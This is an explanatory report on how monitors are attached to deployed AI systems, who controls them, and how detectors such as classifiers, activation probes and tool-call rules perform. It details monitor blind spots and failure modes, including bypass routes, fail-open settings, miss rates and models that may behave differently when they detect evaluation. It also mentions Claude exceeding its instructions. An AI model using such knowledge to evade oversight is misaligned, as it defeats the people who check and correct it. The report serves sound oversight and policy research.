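# How monitoring can be installed on running AI systems, and why it depends on who controls the operator

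## What it takes to monitor a running AI system

Monitoring an AI system means observing what it does while people are using it. The system may be a chatbot that answers the public or an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. To observe either kind, somebody must attach a monitor to the computers it runs on or to the software on them. Usually only the organisation running the system can do that, so regulators, customers and researchers who want to monitor it need that organisation's cooperation or some means of compelling it.

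### From the user's device to the model and back

A deployment is a running model together with the machines, software and people that keep it running. Suppose a customer types a question into a shopping company's chat assistant on a phone. The phone sends the text over an encrypted connection to the application, the software that the shopping company wrote. Without showing the customer, the application adds a set of standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps the customer's order history. It passes all of this to the model's API, the entry point through which other programs send requests to the model. Behind the API, routing software picks a model server, which is a machine with specialised chips and a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). The server computes the answer a fragment at a time and sends it back through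 the application to the phone.

With an agent, the path has a loop. The model may output a request to use a tool, for example to issue a refund. The application issues the refund, returns the result to the model and waits for the next output. This can happen many times before the customer sees anything.

Faults at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate how much of this path lies outside the model. In August and September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three changes to the product around the model. Neither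 the API nor the weights had a fault, so inspecting only the weights would not have revealed the problem.

### Developer, operator, host and user

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator runs the deployed system and has administrator access, which lets it change the system's software and therefore switch its logs and monitors on or off. The host owns the machines and is often a cloud company that rents them out. The user sends requests to the system.

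One company or person may fill several of these roles. A laboratory that serves its own chatbot from its own data centre is developer, operator and host, while a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is operator, host and user. The roles can also be split between companies. In the shopping example, the shopping company administers the application and the model company administers the model servers, so each can attach a monitor only to its own part.

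In this report, "operator" always means the organisation with administrator access to the running system. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses the word for companies and individuals who reach Claude through the API, typically to build products. The shopping company would be an operator in that sense, although it has no administrator access to the servers on which Claude runs. The EU's AI Act defines the word more broadly still (European Commission, *Article 3*), including importers and distributors as well as the "provider" who puts a system on the market and the "deployer" who uses one under its own authority.

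### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test models before release by setting them questions and tasks and by having specialists try to provoke bad behaviour. A March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), explains what these tests miss. Most take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model may also respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

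According to Anthropic's own account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting during the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Monitoring catches real behaviour, but only once the system is already affecting people. A tester usually knows the correct response to a test question, whereas nobody has labelled live traffic with correct responses in advance. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable reference answers among the main obstacles. Testing and monitoring work best together, with faults found in use becoming new tests for the next release.

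The NIST team held three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted monitoring into six kinds by purpose: checking whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is steady, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Most of the report lists problems. Participants had no agreed standard for judging their monitoring, and they were often unsure what to measure or what to do about anomalies. Systems spread over many machines produce fragmented logs, and some organisations avoid thorough monitoring because of its cost. Several contributors worried that a model might behave well only while it detects a monitor.

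Rao and colleagues' report draws on opinions from the first half of 2025 and does not measure how well any monitor performs. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues still found no standardised requirements for monitoring AI systems or for reporting their failures (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a monitoring point, the place in the deployment where it is attached. It also needs a detector, which may be a simple rule or another AI model, to separate acceptable activity from suspect activity. It keeps a log, and its alerts must reach a person or program with the power to intervene.

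The monitoring point limits what even a perfect detector can find. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a computer system. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies the repair and sends a report to an outside address. One detector checks that the repair happens only after approval and a recent checkpoint. Another checks the report's destination and contents. The approval must come from a trusted source, because the model's statement that somebody approved the repair is not evidence that anybody did.

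Ferrando then states exactly when such checks can work. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of the system, obs(τ) the part of a history that reaches the detector, and b(τ) the correct verdict on it. A detector that is always right can exist only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for every pair of histories that can occur. In words, two histories that look the same to the detector must deserve the same verdict. If somebody strips the destination address out of the data, for privacy or for any other reason, and puts no adequate label in its place, then a report to a colleague and a report to a thief look identical, and no improvement in the detector will tell them apart. Blocking both would be safe but would also stop legitimate work. Whoever decides what data the monitoring point passes on has therefore also decided what the monitor can catch.

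In practice, companies use detectors in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Many problems still get through. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The analysis covers production incidents in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how often a monitor would miss a misbehaving model.

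Investigators work from the log afterwards. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for it to include the relevant inputs and outputs, the model version, the system's settings, and any alerts and failures. It also calls for a fixed retention period and protection against alteration. That protection is hard to guarantee against administrators, who may be able to edit the record of their own actions.

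Someone then has to review the alerts. A detector with a low threshold produces many false alarms, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, attributes part of the resulting alert fatigue to choices engineers make when setting up the monitor. Even when the alerts are accurate, there can be too many for people to handle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

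Whether a monitor can intervene depends on when it detects an action. A passive monitor detects an action as it happens or afterwards, so it can raise an alarm but cannot stop the action. An interposing monitor holds the action until the detector returns a verdict. OpenAI's dots, which are agents that run continuously and each have a computer, come with an interposing control. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

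Ferrando proves that an interposing monitor prevents every unsafe action under four conditions:

- Every action passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
- The system handles checks and actions strictly in order, so that nothing changes between the verdict and the act.
- The detector rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a breakdown of the monitor, really does block the action.

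These conditions are hard to meet. Connecting even one tool by a route that bypasses the monitor breaks the first. The last depends on whether engineers set the monitor to let actions through when it breaks down ("fail-open") or to stop them ("fail-closed").

### The four monitoring rights

An operator that runs an AI system on rented computers needs the owner's permission to install a monitor. Once the monitor is running, only the operator can read its logs. Stopping misuse also requires someone or something that can block it as it happens. Outside parties who bear the losses from misuse can't check whether the operator has disabled the monitor or edited the logs, so the monitor doesn't protect them if the operator is the one misusing the system.

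The same four rights exist over a monitor on an AI system, and different parties can hold them.

| Right | In the shop | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| To install | Fix the camera to the wall | Attach a monitor to the software or machines |
| To read | View the recordings | See the alerts, search and export the logs |
| To act | Stop the thief | Block an output, halt an agent, close an account |
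| To verify | Check that the camera works and the footage is genuine | Check that the monitor is running unaltered |

The operator holds all four rights by default, because each requires administrator access. An outsider's rights come from the operator's consent or from a legal duty. The right to read can be broad or narrow. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether a system's logs hold full content or only metadata (such as times and sizes), and who may read, query or export them. An auditor with access only to metadata could confirm that a conversation took place but could not see what it contained.

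OpenAI used its right to act when it closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a self-described expert community (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, OpenAI, 2026). An outside researcher might have spotted the campaign on social media, but could not have closed the accounts. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who can act if monitoring finds something, and had no settled answer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people who are responsible for a system but cannot stop it provide only an illusion of control.

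Outsiders seldom have the right to verify a company's monitoring. One NIST participant asked how anybody could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which appeared in November 2026, describes a pilot that partly answers this question. Four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems, with a secure on-site environment for the work. The pilot gives them real access, but OpenAI set it up, and nothing in a voluntary arrangement obliges a company to continue it.

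### Safety, policing and spying with the same equipment

A monitor that checks a model's answers generally has to read the users' questions too, because whether an answer is dangerous often depends on the question. The operator then has a searchable record of what people asked, which can be used for purposes that have little to do with the model's behaviour.

Before the US midterm elections, Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. Anthropic used the same analysis to study how people use the product and to look for misuse.

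Monitoring can also lead to police involvement. In October 2026 a Florida woman faced a second-degree felony charge after describing violent ideas to Claude (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, people reviewed the conversation, and law enforcement became involved (Tech Times UK, *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*, 2026). Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Such cases are probably not rare, since OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so the number does not show whether referrals are rising.

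An operator, or a government with power over one, could use the same system to spy on users. It could give the detector a list of journalists' names instead of a description of violent threats, and send the alerts to a different office, without changing the monitoring point or the log.

Operators can limit the exposure by publishing only totals or by removing names, though this makes the monitoring less useful. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and cite a warning that timestamps and a record of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. Anthropic faced the same trade-off in 2025. Its internal controls restrict when engineers may look at users' conversations, and the company said, in an account Willison quotes, that these controls made that summer's faults harder to investigate. The controls protect users only as long as the people with administrator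 access leave them in place.

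## Where a monitor can be attached

A monitor can sit at any stage of a request's path from the user's device to the model server, or lower down, on the operating system, network or chips that the server depends on. A monitor near the user can read what people ask for and what the model does in response. One near the chips can detect little more than the kind of work being done, but it needs less help from the people who run the software.

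### From the user's device to the model server

An agent that works on somebody's own computer runs inside a program there, and that program can hold each command until a detector has judged it. Claude Code's auto mode does this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second Claude model checks commands that users would otherwise have to approve themselves. A monitor at this point has access to the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the files the agent changes, but not to other people's sessions or the model's internal workings. Whoever administers the software on the device must grant the monitor access, and can do so remotely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company's administrators can make auto mode the default for all their staff through central settings, and can also turn it off.

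A company can instead send all its AI traffic through a gateway, a server that forwards requests and can record or refuse them. Gusto, a payroll software company, routes its agents' tool traffic through a gateway that inspects prompts and restricts tools (Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*). The gateway has the text of every request that passes through it, and usually the identity of the employee or customer behind it. It misses any traffic that takes another route, and it may miss some or all of the model's written reasoning, because the developer's API may not return it. The company that runs the gateway can install the monitor remotely, without asking the developer.

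The developer's API receives requests from all customers, so a monitor there can find patterns that no single customer could. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A monitor at the API can detect events outside the conversation only if the application reports them back. Contracts can also limit which customers it covers. Anthropic leaves some customers out of these analyses, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to retain their data. Whoever administers the API grants access to install the monitor, and the installation is done remotely.

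A monitor on the model server has access to the most information. Besides prompts and outputs, the server holds the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which many models produce before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The server also holds the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Activations normally stay on the server, so a detector that needs them has to run there. Installing one requires administrator access to the server but not physical access. A monitor on the server still can't detect what happens after the output leaves, such as whether anybody acted on dangerous advice.

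### The machine, the cable and the chip

The model runs on top of the machine's operating system. Cloud companies often divide one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and keep control of the layer underneath. An administrator at this level can list the running programs, the files they open and the connections they make, and can read the chips' built-in counters.

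These counters indicate what a chip is being used for, even though they contain no text. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine metrics once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the chips. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained the classifier on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on consumer chips and tested it on data-centre chips.

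Such a monitor could reveal that a machine rented to answer customers' questions is training a new model instead, but not what the customers asked. Access depends on who owns the machine. A cloud company can read the counters remotely without its tenant's help, because the tenant controls only the software inside its own virtual machine. An operator that owns its hardware controls all the software that reports the readings, so an outsider would have to trust the operator or rely on protections built into the chip.

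A monitor on the network cable cannot read encrypted messages, but it can measure the size and timing of each one. Chatbots usually send an answer in fragments as the model produces it, which gives each conversation a pattern of sizes and timings. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers on these patterns. For many models, the classifiers found 5–20% of the conversations about a sensitive topic such as money laundering, with no false alarms in the tests. Three countermeasures each weakened the method, but none stopped it completely.

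Collecting network traffic is mainly a way to watch users. It reveals little about how the model behaves, and it misses most of the conversations it is meant to detect. But it doesn't need the operator's permission, because an internet provider, or a government with power over one, can collect the traffic. Someone has to be on site to install a new tap on a cable, although network equipment already in place can often copy traffic on a remote command.

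The power supply is the lowest monitoring point. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that feed a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training had a distinctive power signature because each training step ends with an update of the model's weights, which is limited by the speed of the chip's memory. The classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its own training data.

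Unlike the built-in counters, the clamp belongs to the inspector, and the operator's software cannot rewrite its readings. The inspector still needs to be let into the building, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the method to require continuous on-site monitoring. They tested it on one chip, and nobody has yet shown that it works across the many thousands in a large data centre.

| Monitoring point | What it reveals | What it misses | Who must grant access | Remote or on site |
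|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's device or agent software | Instructions, commands, file changes | Other users; the model's activations | Administrator of the device or software | Remote |
| Application or company gateway | Text and tool calls that pass through it, and usually who sent them | Traffic on other routes; activations; sometimes the written reasoning | Company running the application or gateway | Remote |
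| Developer's API | Requests and answers across all customers | Events the application does not report; accounts excluded by contract | Administrator of the API | Remote |
| Model server | Prompts, outputs, written reasoning, activations | What happens after the output leaves | Administrator of the server | Remote |
| Operating system or virtual-machine layer | Programs, files, connections, chip counters | All text, if the monitor reads only the counters | Owner of the machine | Remote |
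| Network cable | Size and timing of encrypted messages, sometimes the topic | The words; most conversations on a given topic | Owner of the network | On site for a new tap, otherwise often remote |
| Chip's power supply | Training, inference or other work | All text | Whoever controls the building | On site |

Only the four upper points matter for judging what a model says and does. Detectors at these points fall into four main types, which differ in what they need to read and how much they cost.

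### A second model that reads the text

The most flexible detector is another language model that reads the conversation and classifies it as acceptable or not. Unlike a list of forbidden words, it can take context into account and recognize paraphrases. But a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study.

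Anthropic uses smaller models, called classifiers, that it has trained for the task. Its engineers write a list of rules about what the classifiers should catch and generate artificial training examples from it. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that guides Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

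Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. This improved protection but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller model to screen all traffic and pass only about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a probe, a detector that reads the activations of the model being monitored and needs very little compute.

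They measured protection by paying people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
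| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving is large. If the older system still added roughly 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the newest one would add less than 1%. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the four failure rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. Testers sent the final system about 198,000 queries and found one serious failure. At the previous version's failure rate, they would have expected one or two, so the result does not show that the final system is stronger.

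The refusal figure for the final version comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The system ran in the background and recorded what it would have done. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe passed about 550 to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused about 5. Nobody knows how many of those 5 were dangerous, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

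### Probes on the model's activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. A probe learns which combinations of these numbers tend to accompany harmful requests. In the simplest kind, engineers collect examples of harmless and harmful text, run them through the model, and fit a weight to each number. If **x**ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, **w** the list of weights and *n* the number of tokens, the probe's score is

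score = (1/n) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) + b

where b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. However, a company that uses somebody else's model through an API cannot run a probe, because it never receives the activations.

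A probe that averages over all tokens fails on long texts, because a harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up less than 0.01% of the average. When Kramár and colleagues tested an averaging probe on such prompts, it missed 99% of the attacks. They then built a probe that missed 3%. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the signal.

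Their study concerned requests for help with cyberattacks, and the probe read only users' inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to classify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers compared the probe with a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to classify each request.

| Type of request | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader |
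|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |

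Neither detector is always better. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it misses twice as many of the conversations where harmful intent emerges over several turns. On one set of requests that testers had disguised, the probe missed 42% and the second model missed 21%. A single accuracy figure for a detector therefore means little without a description of the traffic it was measured on.

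Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. They accepted requests that the probe scored below a lower threshold, flagged those above an upper one, and sent only the uncertain cases in between to the language model. This combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error margins were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

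Setting a threshold means choosing which mistakes matter more. Because real attacks are rare, the Google team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A regulator looking for a single catastrophic request might reverse those weights, and the same probe would produce far more alarms.

### Rules on an agent's tool calls

An agent's most serious harms often come from its actions, so a detector can focus on its tool calls. These are more regular than conversation, and fixed rules can handle many of them. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and search text without further checks, since these actions change nothing. It also allows edits within the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo. Everything else goes to a classifier with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, switching off logs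 or sending internal data outside the company.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers withhold the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive one cannot sway the verdict, and the contents of web pages and files, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent deletes job number 123, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

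The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no judgement errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reasons through whatever the quick one flagged. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the slower stage also raised the share of misses, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

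A miss rate of 17% is low compared with that of people. In a later experiment, a research company hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one of the approval requests they received with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful with practice, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, the gap is so wide that approval by a tired user looks like a weak safeguard. Anthropic doesn't give a percentage for the extra computing the check requires, only saying that it uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call.

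Some rules concern a sequence of actions, for example that a shop must not ship a product until the customer has paid. Checking each action separately cannot enforce this. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about order and time. The shipping rule becomes

(¬ship) U paid

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A language model reads each new input and output and labels the events in it, such as "paid" or "ship". An ordinary program then updates the rule. If the label is "paid", the shop has satisfied the rule and the program stops tracking it. If the label is "ship" and no payment has come, the program reports a violation. After any other event, the rule carries over unchanged to the next step.

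Splitting the work this way helps because language models are poor at the second part, checking a sequence of events against the rules. When Alamdari and colleagues asked models to judge whole sequences by themselves, accuracy fell as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the program, matched or beat the most capable models working alone. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so a company that rents a model from somebody else can run the method at its own gateway. It still depends on correct labels. If the model labels a promise to pay as a payment, the program can reach the wrong verdict even though it applies the rules correctly.

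### Statistics that hide individual chats

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, shows how people use a system without anybody reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and Clio groups similar summaries. It discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a further check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and totals.

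Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

Clio discards small groups, so it cannot find a single person planning an attack, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is unsuitable for detecting rare but serious misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it therefore removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and links the results back to accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read the flagged conversations. An outsider who reads only the published statistics cannot tell when the operator has removed these protections.

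Summaries can leak private information even with all the protections on. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran on their own machines, using artificial medical chats. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those tests did not consider an attacker among the outside researchers or their acquaintances. Their attack has worked only on a copy, and they acknowledge that using it on the live service might require planting a very large number of conversations.

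Google's researchers have looked for a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what attackers might try. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition, compares what a system would publish from two sets of data, D and D′, that differ by one record. For a system M and any set of possible results S, it requires

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where P is a probability and ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. In words, adding or removing one conversation may change the chance of any published result only slightly, so the result reveals little about that conversation. To achieve this, *Urania* (2025) releases only keywords that several conversations share. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, go further and publish an artificial table whose rows describe no real conversation but whose overall proportions approximate the real ones. On a public set of chats,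 analysts' factual questions got correct answers from this table more often than from the best earlier private method, by an average of 12.7 percentage points.

Differential privacy guarantees that removing one conversation can hardly change the output, so the output cannot be used to flag a single conversation. Differentially private statistics could let a regulator check how often people ask a chatbot for medical advice, but finding one dangerous user requires a detector that exposes individuals. The guarantee applies to a single record, so if each conversation counts as one record, a person with hundreds of conversations has weaker protection than a person with one.

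### Why most alarms are false

The detectors that do expose individuals can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when harmful chats are rare. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million chats a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it would flag about 90 harmful chats and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Chats per day | Flagged |
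|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,090 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if a share p of chats is harmful, the detector catches a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate f. Catching every harmful chat instead of 90% would add only 10 real alarms to the same 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless chat in 110,000. Google's probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, which would mean about 70,000 false alarms a day on this traffic.

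A second detector can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it examines only the flagged chats, keeps 95% of the real alarms and clears 99% of the false ones. About 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real, although the system now misses 14 harmful chats a day instead of 10. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same innocent questions about chemistry, the second will clear far fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, which is one reason to pair a probe with a classifier.

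How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with an alarm. If the operator only refuses to answer, 10,000 people a day receive an unjustified refusal, but they can rephrase the question, and no staff have to read the chats. Closing an account or calling the police would be reckless when the alarm is 99% likely to be false, so a person has to check first. Reading all 10,090 flagged chats at two minutes each takes about 336 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring against human checks as one of the unsettled questions.

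Those 42 people need the right to read private conversations, nearly all of them innocent, because they could not pick out the 90 real alarms from metadata alone. An outside inspector who wanted to act on individual alarms would need the same right.

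## Who has access under each way of hosting a model

Who may read those flagged chats depends on who runs the model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 through its own apps and API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The companies that handle a prompt differ by route, and so can the holders of the four monitoring rights. To know whom to approach, a regulator therefore needs to know which route a company uses as well as which model.

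### The developer runs the service

A developer that serves its own model administers both the API and the model servers, which gives it all four rights. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of its API customers' traffic for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and OpenAI's classifier results for them. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. A customer can keep its content out of these logs only with OpenAI's approval.

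This access can expose an operation in great detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and could follow the group's planning as well as its attacks. They found, for example, that it had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, which a guest with an infected phone would have had little chance of discovering.

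Monitoring an account's activity does not always reveal who is using it. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, obtained a victim's AI API keys (the credentials programs use to identify themselves to an API). They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner, so the monitor has to detect a change in how the key is used.

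Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show what share of misuse the company catches. Some leads may not have come from its own monitors, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources alongside the company's detection tools. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their stronger safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and customers could use it for less than three of the nine months in question.

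A developer also has access only to its own traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes attackers who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and who sometimes use different AI models for different parts of an operation. One example in the full text, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), is a golf-themed reply to a stranger's Facebook post from a network of fraudsters who befriend people before taking their money. The reply's text is harmless, so a detector that had only the text would have no basis for flagging it.

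### A cloud company resells the model

Many organisations prefer to get a model from the cloud company that already stores their data. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS processes any prompts and answers it retains and does not pass them to the developer, so AWS is both operator and host.

How closely AWS monitors traffic depends on the model. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but only if a classifier has flagged it, and automated systems then examine it. For Claude Fable, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For Claude Opus 4.8, it keeps no traffic, according to its *Data retention*. AWS makes an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which it may store, review and report to the authorities. It can also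 suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

Customers choose how much retention to allow, but AWS blocks requests to Fable from customers who allow none. AWS staff review content only for models whose developers require human review as a condition of access. Anthropic can therefore require monitoring of Fable on Bedrock, but it cannot read the results.

This division is recent. When Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, AWS described that setting as a legacy option and shared no content with developers. The right to read customers' content had moved to a different company within five months, so an auditor working from the June terms would now send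 questions to the wrong company.

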